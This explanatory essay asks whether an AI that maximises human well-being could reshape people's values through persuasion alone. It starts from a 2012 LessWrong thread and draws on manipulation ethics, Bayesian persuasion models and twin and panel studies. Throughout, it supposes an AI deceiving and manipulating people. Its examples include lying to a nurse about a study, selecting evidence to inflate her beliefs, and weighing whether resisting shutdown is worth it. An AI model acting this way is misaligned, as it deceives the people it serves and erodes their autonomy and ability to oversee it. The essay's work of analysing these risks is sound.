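# Can an AI radically change human values through persuasion alone, and would the resulting outrage constrain it?

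## What is the question, and where did it come from?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety study, among other things, what goals an AI should have and what it might do to people while pursuing a goal that seemed harmless. A standard example is an AI given the task of making people as happy as possible. It could improve their circumstances, for example by curing diseases or finding them better jobs, but it could also change the people themselves so that they are content with whatever is easiest to provide. Writers have often imagined this change as brain surgery or some future equivalent. A narrower question is whether an AI could get the same result just by talking to people, and whether their anger at the attempt would constrain it.

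The question in this form goes back to LessWrong, a discussion site whose members write about rationality and the dangers of advanced AI. On 9 May 2012 a user called Alerus, who mentioned that he did academic research in AI, posted a thought experiment there. He asked readers to suppose an AI that fits the following description:

1. Its goal is to maximise subjective human well-being. Alerus meant more by this than a physical sensation of pleasure: well-being depends on facts about each person's mind.
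2. It models that well-being "well", by which he meant at least as well as the best human judge can work out what another person values.
3. It cannot manually rewire a brain to change what someone values. Its power over people's values is "limited by what we as humans are capable of today".

He asked whether anyone should worry about building this machine, and whether it would be a "friendly AI", the site's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way.

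He granted that building such a machine would take some exceptionally large technical achievements. When commenters complained that nobody could define "rewiring" precisely, he replied that he had simply assumed it away to see what problems remained. He was not offering the ban on rewiring as a safety measure. Discussions of AIs that maximise happiness tended to stop at "it will rewire us", and he wanted to know whether that was the only danger. He asked whether the machine, if placed in present-day society, would behave badly at once or only after inventing new technology. The site's readers voted the post down to minus nine and left 58 comments.

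The assumption about rewiring is looser than it looks. It could mean that the AI has only the kinds of tool that people have, such as argument and deception, but may be much better with them. Or it could mean that the AI has no more effect on anyone than a human would. One commenter saw the gap and remarked that an AI no more manipulative than the man across the street is safe enough, while one that matches the most manipulative person alive is not very reassuring. In his replies Alerus mostly spoke of a limit on methods, and he accepted that the AI would be better at persuasion than he was. (He and his critics also disagreed about what the word "persuasion" covers, since some of them counted a child's whole upbringing.)

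The argument relies on four terms, which a nurse's choice between jobs at two hospitals can illustrate. She has two small children, and looking after her family is one of her *values*, a broad, lasting standard of what matters that guides where she lives and how she votes as much as where she works. She approves of the new shift system at one of the hospitals, which is an *attitude*, a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. She would rather have regular hours than higher pay, which is a *preference*, a ranking of one outcome above another. Her values are one source of that preference, and her rent is probably another. Her *subjective well-being* is how well her life goes by her own feelings and standards, and it will drop if she takes the better-paid job and misses her children's bedtime every night.

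A colleague could reverse a mother's attitude to a shift system in five minutes by pointing out that it means more weekends on duty. That would work because she cares about her children, and it would leave that value unchanged. To change the value itself, someone would have to make her care less about her children in every decision where they now matter to her. An AI that maximises her well-being could in principle either satisfy the value or change it. It could find her a job with regular hours, or it could persuade her to stop caring about being home for bedtime, so that a better-paid job with irregular hours would suit her.

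### The argument from outrage

Alerus's original post contains a short version of his argument. He imagined the objection that the AI would wire everybody into virtual-reality machines, where it could easily keep them satisfied. He thought this would fail because people would resent being plugged in by force and losing their autonomy. Their well-being would fall, so the AI would have done badly by its own measure. He made an exception for Cypher, the character in the film *The Matrix* who asks to go back into the simulation.

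The exception matters more than he suggested. Cypher loses nothing by going back to the simulation, because he already prefers it. If an AI could first persuade people to share that preference, the resentment that was supposed to protect them would be gone before anyone was plugged in.

The example also depends on autonomy having a place in the AI's picture of well-being. *On the fragility of values*, another post from the same community, has a toy model of what happens otherwise. Suppose that a good world has a hundred components, among them friendship, love and autonomy, and that the score U of a world is the score of its weakest component:

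U = min(u₁, u₂, …, u₁₀₀)

Let V be the same function without the autonomy term, which its designers forgot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one world has 9 of everything and a second has 10 of everything except autonomy, of which it has none. U gives the first world 9 and the second 0. V gives them 9 and 10, so a machine that maximises V chooses the world without autonomy. The post's author considered human values reasonably robust once somebody has coded all of them, but fragile during the coding. Alerus's assumption about modelling amounts to stipulating that nothing important is missing.

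In the comments he extended the virtual-reality reasoning to persuasion. He never set the argument out in order, but his replies add up to this:

1. Opinions do not all come from persuasion. They have to start somewhere, people think for themselves, and no one can flip another person's mind like a switch.
2. Humanity resists destructive changes in values, as it did when it went to war with Nazi Germany.
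3. An attempt to change the values of humanity as a whole would therefore cause outrage, and people would work to shut the AI down.
4. Outrage and conflict lower subjective well-being, which is the quantity that the AI maximises.
5. So the AI would refrain.

Alerus based the second premise on a view about moral history. He thought that moralities compete and that those which make societies more successful tend to last, so an advanced society would be hard to push towards ruinous ones. A commenter answered that a change can be very bad without being ruinous, since a complex society could run perfectly well with the gender roles of the 1950s or a taste for torturing cute animals. Alerus replied that women had disliked those roles, which would itself count against the roles for this AI, and that the roles had wasted half of society's talent. This is a fair answer about gender roles, but it barely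 addresses the torture of animals, and Alerus conceded that attitudes to killing animals might be easier to manipulate.

The fourth premise makes the argument interesting. This AI counts everyone's misery against its own goal, whereas a dictator who sets out to remake a population can leave others to suffer the consequences of their resistance. But the conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the five lines. People have to notice what is happening to them, and the harm from their outrage has to exceed whatever the AI would gain from a population that is easier to please. Alerus came close to stating the second assumption himself. He wrote that an AI planning to wipe out its opponents and condition later generations would need to be very confident of success, because the risk of failure and the damage of war would otherwise lower the expected value (the average of the possible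 results, weighted by their probabilities). On that account, the AI's restraint depends on its estimates, and different estimates could favor going ahead.

### What the commenters objected to

Most of the resistance to Alerus came down to a handful of points:

- Humans have already brought one another to values as far apart as Nazism and Jainism, an Indian religion of strict non-violence, so a limit to human methods is hardly a limit.
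- An AI would persuade far better than any human, and could convince people of pretty much whatever it liked.
- The phrase about modelling well-being well conceals the entire difficulty of building a friendly AI.
- The AI could create new people who are easier to satisfy.

Alerus responded to the example of Nazism by saying that the rest of the world had fought it. He responded to the claim about superhuman persuasion by saying that intelligence does not mean being able to do anything, and that his critics needed to justify their claim. They gave examples of human influence, such as religious founders and the diamond company De Beers, which taught people to want diamonds. None of them had a measurement of what a machine could do, and in 2012 there was hardly anything to measure.

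The complaint about modelling drew on years of the community's writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, had argued in *What I Think, If Not Why* that an AI that improves itself will by default be unfriendly. In his account, researchers with shallow insight build a system that changes itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does so. Once it is clever enough to improve itself reliably, whatever values it then has become permanent. He also thought a phrase like "make people happy" could not describe what a friendly AI values. To readers who had accepted these arguments, Alerus seemed to start by assuming that the problem of building a friendly AI was already solved.

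*Magical Categories* describes a dispute over a similar shortcut. The proposal was to build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to hard-wire what they had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. The objection was that a machine with those values would be satisfied with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. The proposer replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would never be fooled by anything so crude. He was probably right about how well it would recognise expressions, but a machine that can tell a smiling woman from a picture of one can still have a goal that either of them satisfies.

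Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, interprets the difficulty of specifying human values as the same difficulty we face with nearly any non-trivial concept, since a brief sentence won't fully capture either. On this reading, getting an AI to understand values is a special case of getting AI right. If that is correct, Alerus was entitled to assume the problem solved for the sake of argument, as an engineer may assume a working engine when asking how a car handles on ice.

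One commenter went further and held that modelling human well-being is the same as being friendly, provided the machine maximises what it models. Alerus convincingly replied that the usual worry about an AI that maximises what humans value is that it will change what they value into something easier to maximise. A perfect model does not remove that worry, because the machine could use it to predict how the nurse would feel in each possible future, including some in which the nurse no longer minds about bedtime.

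The point about new people is harder to dismiss. Alerus answered that existing people would hate the idea and that their well-being would drop, but he admitted that this answer might fail if the AI created an enormous number of new people all at once. That depends on whether the AI counts total or average well-being, which his post did not specify. On the usual utilitarian reading, it counts the total, so if a billion people lose two units of well-being each, 300 million new people with ten units each more than make up for it. This is a reason to doubt that the AI would be safe, but it has no bearing on the power of persuasion, since everyone already alive keeps the values they had.

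### Ability and motive

Alerus challenged his critics to name a set of values that an AI could persuade humanity to adopt and that would make well-being easier to maximise. This challenge combines two independent questions. The first is whether an AI would be able to radically change what most people value through persuasion alone. The second is whether an AI that maximises well-being would have a motive to do so.

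An AI might be able to change people's values radically but have no reason to. People would then be safe for as long as its goal stayed the same, but the same AI with a different goal could change their values. Or it might have a strong reason but lack the ability, in which case it might make a clumsy attempt or work on acquiring better tools. That last possibility bears directly on Alerus's question, because an AI that behaves well only until it has invented the tools it needs is not friendly.

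Much of the thread confused whether an AI could change people's values with whether it would choose to. Commenters cited Nazism as evidence that people's values can change a great deal. Alerus replied in part that the Nazis did not care about the outrage they caused and that his AI would. This may be true, but it concerns motive and doesn't address the evidence about ability. His critics made the opposite mistake when they argued that an AI could convince anybody of anything and took this as proof of the danger, because being able to change people doesn't give an AI a reason to do it.

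The two questions are related because an AI that expects its persuasion to fail has less to gain by trying, as Alerus noticed when he wrote about the losses from a failed war. But answering one doesn't answer the other, and they require different evidence. Experiments and history can show how far people's values move and under what pressure. The motive depends on what the AI's goal rewards, especially whether the AI judges a changed person's life by her earlier standards or by the ones it gave her.

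## What counts as persuasion alone?

Alerus and his critics disagreed about what an AI could do "through persuasion alone" partly because they meant different things by the phrase. In the comments on his post *Is friendly AI trivial if the AI cannot rewire human values*, Alerus said that he could influence another person's values only by arguing persuasively, or perhaps by deceiving them about certain things. One critic thought this far too narrow, writing that a baby has hardly any opinions and that its surroundings can turn it into almost anything. On that view, everything a person has ever perceived counts as persuasion.

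Each of them could appeal to the original post, which limited the AI to what humans can do today. Parents and schools shape children today, so an AI that brought up a child would stay within the limit. The phrase "persuasion alone" came later in the thread and covers much less. When the critic then imagined an AI that controls everything someone sees and hears, Alerus replied that this was a very different argument, because such control requires technology that nobody has yet. He added that a society with that technology would also have very good computer security, so the AI would struggle to do this unnoticed.

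Everyday English uses the word even more broadly than the critic did, since a mugger with a gun can "persuade" people to hand over their wallets. Philosophers often use it more narrowly, for giving people reasons they can examine, which excludes deception. The most useful sense for Alerus's question lies in between. *Persuasion* in this narrow sense means changing people's minds through what one says to them, whether true or deceptive, without using force, controlling their surroundings or intervening in their brains. *Environmental control* means shaping people through their upbringing, their institutions or everything they see and hear.

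Suppose that an AI sets out to make the nurse care less about being home for her children's bedtime, so that the better-paid job will suit her. It could use any of these means:

| Means | What the AI might do | Alerus's view |
|---|---|---|
| Open argument | Give her its reasons for thinking that bedtimes matter less than money | Persuasion |
| Selective information | Show her only true stories of nurses who regretted turning down better pay | Not discussed, but close to deception |
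| Deception | Tell her that a study found evening absences good for children, when no such study exists | Persuasion, "perhaps" |
| Social pressure | Tell her that her colleagues think she lacks ambition | Not discussed |
| Control of the information supply | Choose everything that she reads, sees and hears | A different argument |
| Upbringing | Raise her from birth to find bedtimes unimportant | Would cause outrage |
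| Brain intervention | Alter her brain so that she stops minding | Ruled out by assumption |

The critic counted everything here except brain intervention as persuasion. The order roughly reflects how well the nurse can still examine what she is told. She can answer an argument, and she can check a lie if she has another source. If the AI chooses all her sources, she has nothing to check them against. A small child doesn't yet have settled standards for judging sources.

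A single scale can't capture all the differences, because a lie and a threat to sulk work in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), by the philosopher Robert Noggle, describes a proposal to use two scales, one running from rational persuasion to outright lying and the other from rational persuasion to coercion. Social pressure fits the narrow definition if the AI only tells the nurse that her colleagues look down on her, but not if it surrounds her with colleagues who really do, because that is control of her environment.

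Noggle's entry, revised in March 2026, also separates ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips and exaggeration, from global manipulation. The global kind comes from debates about free will, in which philosophers imagine somebody reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states through methods such as neural engineering or a radical programme of indoctrination. In these terms, Alerus was asking whether ordinary manipulation could have a global effect. His critic answered yes, but largely by adding methods of the global kind.

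### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

The argument from outrage requires people to notice what the AI is doing to them. If manipulation works only while it stays hidden, noticing it would also be enough to stop it, and Alerus would have a second defence.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of online manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) fits this hope. They define it as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. Suppose an AI learns that the nurse worries about money late at night and sends her job advertisements at that hour. If she doesn't know why they arrive then, and couldn't easily find out, this is manipulation by their definition even if every advertisement is accurate.

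In his own 1996 account, Noggle held that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. The account does not mention concealment. The ideals are those of the person doing the influencing, so a bigot who sincerely spreads his own false beliefs is not manipulating anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. By this account, the late-night advertisements are manipulative if the AI is trying to draw more of the nurse's attention to money than it thinks money deserves in the decision.

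The two accounts disagree most clearly about pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or its purpose, and the victim of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as a serious problem for the view that manipulation is covert. Defenders of that view can reply that a person who sees the pressure and cannot resist it is a victim of coercion, while a person who could have resisted has acted on a bad reason. Either way, they say, the decision remains her own. This reply keeps the definition, but it means that some of the most familiar examples of manipulation no longer count as manipulation. A mother who gives in to the fortieth request against her better judgement is hardly coerced like someone held at gunpoint, and the fortieth request gave her no reason that the first didn't. In 2025 Noggle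 extended his account to cover her case. He now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that acting against one's better judgement is a mistake just as a false belief is. He concedes that this explanation of pressure may not convince everyone.

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* also accepts that manipulation can be overt, and defines it as careless influence, meaning that the manipulator does not care whether the method reveals any reasons to the target. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because the old word suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care. This version suits a machine particularly well. An AI that chose whichever sentence was most likely to move the nurse, regardless of whether the sentence gave her a reason, would be manipulating her without malice and perhaps openly.

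Concealment is therefore common in manipulation but probably not essential to it. *Manipulation* is a reasonable name for any influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, whether or not they notice it. This is awkward for Alerus, because people can't be angry about an influence they never discover, and they can still give in to one they notice.

### What control of the evidence can do

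The critic's boldest claim was about a listener with no psychological weaknesses at all. The critic wrote that whoever chose everything a perfect Bayesian superintelligence ever learned could lead it to believe anything at all, provided that it had no "priors of 0 or 1". A Bayesian holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

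Statisticians call the quantity in brackets the likelihood ratio. A prior is the probability before the evidence, and the critic adds the proviso about priors because odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied by any number.

Suppose the nurse gives a 1% probability to the claim that children do better when their mothers are often out in the evening. Her odds are 1 to 99. The AI shows her ten independent reports, each twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Each report doubles her odds, so all ten raise them to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. The AI could do this using only genuine reports, by leaving out those that count against the claim.

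A more suspicious listener would ask how likely the AI was to come up with a favourable report whether or not the claim was true. If it would come up with one 99 times in 100 when the claim is true and 90 times in 100 when it is false, each report multiplies her odds by only 1.1. Ten reports multiply them by about 2.6, which takes her from 1% to roughly 2.6%. If the AI could always come up with a favourable report, she should stay at 1%.

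But her suspicion has to be strong enough. If the correct ratio is 1 and she uses 1.1, 73 reports will still take her to 91%, and an AI could easily supply that many.

If the AI controlled everything she sees, it could also be subtler than piling up one-sided reports and show her exactly the mixture of evidence she would see if the claim were true, including the right share of contrary findings. Suppose she allows a 1% chance that someone is feeding her such an imitation. In 10,000 situations like hers, the claim is true in 100, and the evidence looks right in all of them. The claim is false in the other 9,900, but in 99 of those an imitation makes the evidence look just as right. However much evidence arrives, she can never tell the 100 situations from the 99, so her belief cannot rise much above 50%.

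The critic's claim is therefore too strong. A perfect Bayesian that took the possibility of control seriously from the start would not accept every conclusion its controller pushed. But this protection depends entirely on that initial suspicion. If the nurse thinks the chance of such an imitation is one in a million, her belief can rise to about 99.99%. Few people have any estimate of how likely such an imitation is.

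Economists have worked out a stricter limit for cases where the listener knows how the persuader produced the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates it with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must report the full results honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

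Without any investigation she would always acquit. An investigation that revealed the whole truth would get him convictions in 30% of cases. His best design always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it also points to guilt for three out of every seven innocent defendants. Among 100 defendants it gives these results:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
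| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge knows that half of such defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict because the model settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

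The judge's average belief is still the 30% she started with, because she now gives guilt a probability of 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40. The prosecutor cannot design an investigation that changes that average, because if a rational judge expected the results to raise her belief, she would have raised it already. He would gain nothing if he wanted only to raise her average belief, but he gains here because the judge convicts once her belief reaches 50%. He makes the incriminating results just strong enough for a conviction, and he loses nothing from the exonerating results because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

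There is also a limit to how often he can get her to convict. If her prior probability of guilt is below 50%, the highest possible conviction rate is twice that prior, so if she thought only 1% of defendants were guilty, he could get convictions in at most 2% of cases. The limit is higher when people will act on a weaker belief. Allowing him to lie would not help him either. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender does at least as well in their model as in any other form of communication with the same rational listener, including forms that let him send any message he likes.

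An AI talking to such people could push many of them past the level of belief at which they sign a contract or vote yes, but it could not shift their average belief in its favour. Real listeners rarely know how someone chose what they are reading, or with what probabilities. An economist who applied the model to persuasive AI in a LessWrong post, also called *Bayesian persuasion*, expected that even listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. Experiments would have to show how far real people fall short of the judge.

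### From beliefs to values

The prosecutor's persuasion does not change the judge's values. She wants just verdicts before and after the investigation, because the prosecutor in the model cannot change what she gains or loses from a verdict. Kamenica (2019), in a review of the research that followed, writes that most economists take behaviour to depend on people's preferences, information and available means. He defines persuasion as working only through information.

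The standard formula for a rational choice shows why this matters:

expected value of an option = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × how much the person values it)

Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the probabilities a person assigns to outcomes but leaves how much she values each outcome unchanged. Even a controller who could make the nurse believe any factual claim would therefore still have to work with what she cares about. If she came to believe that her children do better when she is out in the evening, she might take the better-paid job because she loves them. The critic's argument about Bayesians shows much less about values than the critic seems to have assumed.

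Some values do rest on beliefs, however. A man may follow a strict religious law because he believes that God commands it. The law guides how he eats, marries and works, so it is a value in the full sense, but he may well give it up if someone convinces him that there is no God. One of Alerus's commenters took religious founders as proof that the human power to change values is virtually unlimited. Some of that power may have come from changing what people believed about the world, which in turn changed their standards. The De Beers example may not involve a change in values at all, since people could have learned to want diamonds by coming to see them as proof of a love they already cared about.

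An argument can also change a person's values directly when they are unsure of them. The nurse may think there is a right answer to how much a mother owes her work, and may treat the opinion of someone she trusts as evidence about it. Or she may learn from an argument that two of her values conflict, and may then have to decide which to weaken. These changes can be reasonable, and people often welcome them.

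A false belief can also start a change in values that a person's circumstances, rather than any argument, complete. Suppose the AI lies to the nurse about the study and she takes the better-paid job for her children's sake. At first she hates missing their bedtime. After five years among colleagues who all work evenings, she no longer thinks about it much, and she would not go back to regular hours if someone offered them. The AI persuaded her, in the narrow sense, of only one false statement, and her new surroundings then changed what she valued.

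## Where do people's values come from, if not from persuasion?

Alerus's remark that opinions have to start somewhere is hard to dispute, because if people got all their opinions from persuaders, the first persuader would have had none to pass on. One critic in the thread under *Is friendly AI trivial if the AI cannot rewire human values* still thought this offered no protection against an AI's persuasion, because every human being "was shaped purely by environment + genes".

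The critic's premise is true almost by definition, because geneticists use "environment" for every influence on a person that isn't genetic, including the womb, the childhood home and the workplace. Deliberate persuasion is a small part of that. The nurse may care about bedtimes because her own mother worked nights, although nobody was trying to convince her of anything. So Alerus and his critic can both be right. How much an AI that can only talk could change people's values depends on how much of those values comes from influences that talk could replace or undo.

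### Inheritance

Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, estimated how far genes account for differences in political attitudes. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half, like ordinary siblings. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. Suppose that a share G of the differences between people comes from genes, and a share S from surroundings that twins have in common. Then:

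correlation between identical twins = G + S

correlation between fraternal twins = ½G + S

The heritability, G, is twice the difference between the identical twins' correlation and the fraternal twins' correlation. The variation not explained by G or S comes from experiences that only one twin had, or from measurement error.

The data came from thousands of American twin pairs, mainly in Virginia. The twins reacted to 28 short prompts, such as "death penalty" and "school prayer", by agreeing, disagreeing or saying they were uncertain. Each conservative answer scored +1 and each liberal answer −1, so the total could run from −28 to +28. The estimates can differ by a hundredth from what the formulas give, because of rounding:

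| | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genes | Shared surroundings | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total conservatism score | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Average of the 28 single items | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Children seem to get their party affiliation largely from the home they grew up in, but genes have more influence on how conservative they are. The total conservatism score is also closer to a value than any single item is, because it sums up a person's leaning across many subjects. Alford and colleagues suspect that genes work indirectly, through personality traits such as openness to unfamiliar things, and that they may affect how flexible a person's attitudes are more than what those attitudes are. If so, some people are by nature easier to persuade than others.

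The usual objection to twin studies is that parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. If that treatment makes identical twins' politics more alike, the studies wrongly credit genes. Beckwith and Morris (2008), in *Twin Studies of Political Behavior*, add that molecular genetics has largely replaced the twin method, partly because of the assumptions the twin method requires. Replying to another critic, Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2008), in *Beyond Liberals and Conservatives to Political Genotypes and Phenotypes*, point to parents who are wrong about whether their twins are identical, as 20 to 30% are in some studies. Fraternal twins whose parents thought they were identical were no more alike than other fraternal twins. Alford, Funk and Hibbing also ask why parents would raise fraternal twins to share a party but not attitudes.

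That last argument is good but not decisive, because twins could copy a party label from their parents and pick up their attitudes from friends, and identical twins have the same friends more often than fraternal twins do. Twins who grew up apart provide stronger evidence. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a heritability of 0.56 among such twins on the same kind of conservatism scale. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations on new data and found little support for them. The exact heritability is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

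Heritability describes differences between people in a particular population, so 0.43 is not the part of a person's conservatism that nobody can change. If an AI made every twin in the sample three points more conservative, the correlations and the heritability would stay the same. A critic of Alford and colleagues cited a related experiment on mice. Researchers had bred one line of mice to run mazes well and another to run them badly, and in standard cages the heritability of the skill was high. In dull cages without toys both lines did badly, in enriched cages both did well, and heritability fell to zero in each case. In their reply, Alford and colleagues took this to show that extreme surroundings can hide the influence of genes. The experiment also shows that, at least in mice, someone with full control of the surroundings can sometimes override a difference that is strongly heritable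 in ordinary life.

Upbringing has less lasting force than the critic in the thread assumed, however. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, combined repeated surveys of twins during childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before young adulthood, while the influence of the family and other shared surroundings grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. Then, among people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, a sizeable genetic influence appeared, and it remained stable throughout adult life. An AI that raised the nurse to find bedtimes unimportant might therefore lose some of its hold on her when she moved out. (These were ordinary homes, though, and an AI's home might not be.)

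Genes seem to affect the political views adults start with more than how those views later change. Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues surveyed Danish twins three times over ten years for *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*. *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* (Dolan, 2024) reports that they found no sign that genes contributed to changes in the twins' views during that time. Changes on social questions such as crime came from surroundings the twins shared, and changes on economic questions came partly from individual experiences, which could include losing a job. Persuasion could be part of the shared surroundings, but the study cannot separate it from the rest.

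### Shared rules and quick judgements

Twin studies measure only differences between people, so they cannot detect anything that all humans inherit alike. Comparisons between societies can at least show what nearly everyone values. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgements on seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where a record described open theft as admirable because it showed dominance.

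This doesn't prove that the rules are inborn, since societies with similar problems could have arrived at similar rules separately. The societies also disagree about which rule comes first. A country can praise both loyalty to relatives and fairness, and still prosecute an official who hires his brother. An AI would have hardly any precedent for convincing people that helping one's family is wrong, but plenty for persuading them to put work before family more often.

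People also make many moral judgements quickly, before they have thought of any reason for them. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that judgement normally comes first and that people mostly reason afterwards to defend what they already feel. His best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception and no bad consequences. People who heard it tended to condemn the pair at once, then give reasons that the story had already ruled out. They often kept their verdict even after running out of reasons.

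If Haidt is right, refuting someone's reasons often won't change their judgement, because the reasons didn't produce it. A persuader would do better to tell a story that evokes a different feeling, a kind of influence Haidt's account allows for. But the example may be weaker evidence for his view than it seems. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many people did not believe the assurance that nothing bad would follow. These people had a reason for their verdict, so evidence about the consequences might have changed it.

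### Other people and living conditions

Children's views resemble their parents', but this could be due to shared genes as well as teaching. Willoughby et al. (2021) therefore studied adoptive families alongside biological ones. Judging by the figures for party affiliation, the home does seem to matter for some things. Much of what children learn at home comes from watching.

Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, treat this kind of learning as a second system of inheritance, through which people copy parents, teachers and peers. They give particular attention to conformity, by which they mean that people copy the commonest behaviour around them more often than its frequency alone would lead them to. If a share p of the population holds some value, and D measures how strongly people conform, the share after a round of copying is:

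new p = p + D × p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

With D at 0.5, a value that 60% of people hold rises to 62.4%, while one that 40% hold falls to 37.6%. So conformity works against an unusual value until about half of the people being copied hold it, and after that helps it spread. These figures come from a model, not from measurements, and real people also copy those they admire, which can help a small minority. Still, the model suggests that the AI would have trouble changing the nurse's values while her friends and colleagues all keep putting their children first.

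Values also respond to how safe life is. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) use surveys from dozens of countries to argue that people who grow up poor or in danger care more about order, religion and economic security, and less about free choice and self-expression, than people who grow up taking survival for granted. They argue that values form mostly before adulthood, so a country's values may lag decades behind its prosperity.

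The evidence for this has weaknesses. Rich and poor countries differ in many ways, and some values may help to create prosperity instead of resulting from it. The measurement can also mislead. Inglehart's older test asked people to choose among four national goals, one of which was to fight rising prices. *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies* (Clarke and Dutt, 1991) showed that when people's worries moved from inflation to unemployment, they stopped choosing that goal. The test then counted some of them as caring more about self-expression, although they may only have been afraid for their jobs. Yet even a weaker version of the theory would mean that an AI could change a population's values by making people secure, without arguing with them. An AI that maximises well-being would probably do this by accident, because making people secure improves their well-being.

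### How much do adults change?

None of this would protect adults if their values stayed as easy to change as a child's. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested this with 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The same people answered the questions three times over four years. One of the paper's examples, which closely fits the nurse's case, is whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home.

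They compared two models of how someone answers such a question year after year:

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled disposition: answer now = personal baseline + temporary influences

Under active updating, an influence changes the starting point for every later answer, so the most recent answer best predicts the next and older answers add nothing. Under a settled disposition, a person's answers vary around a fixed baseline. An answer from four years ago then predicts the next one as well as an answer from two years ago does, and the average of the two predicts it better than either.

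The question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape shows how the test works. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been slips or passing moods, about half of the 257, or roughly 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. The actual number was 147. The difference of about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, is the only sign that anyone changed their mind for good. This question was among the quarter with the most evidence of lasting change.

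There was no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions (about 40%). On most questions, less than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and the share was never more than 5%. Confidence in the executive branch changed the most, but largely because a new president took office between interviews.

These figures show that adults don't drift much under ordinary conditions, but they don't show that nobody could move them. The survey covers ordinary American life between 2006 and 2014, when no one was making a sustained effort to change these particular people. The method also ignores any shift that moves everybody's answers equally in one direction, which a successful campaign by an AI might produce. Even a low rate of change can add up, since a fifth of the population would have changed after 40 years if a different 1% made a lasting change every two years.

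All six questions about gay rights were exceptions, showing lasting change during years when leaders of both parties were changing their own positions. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising, but Kiley and Vaisey found few people who had changed their minds about it. Lasting changes were also more common in things that other people reinforce. Someone who starts going to church, for example, makes friends there who expect her the next Sunday. Switching party tended to last longer than a private change in ideology, which nothing outside the person reinforces. An AI trying to keep the nurse persuaded would therefore do well to get her into a group.

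*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* says that research in this field has generally found low rates of lasting change in adults, though people do sometimes make large shifts. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, objects that this conclusion comes from panels that ran for only a few years. Longer panels increasingly show change after major life events. Using six long-running panels, he proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but adults can still adapt. The disagreement matters less for persuasion than for psychology, because even if major life events change adults' values, that is not change through argument.

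Most of the survey's questions concern attitudes, and broad values are probably steadier still. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges nineteen basic values in a circle, where neighbours such as kindness and tolerance support each other and opposites such as ambition and concern for others compete. People differ in the order in which they rank these values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that this order usually changes only gradually, over years, although the priorities people report at a given moment move more easily. In the paper's own experiment, a short chat with an AI shifted these reported priorities, but the effect had largely gone by the next task.

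### How a population changes when its members don't

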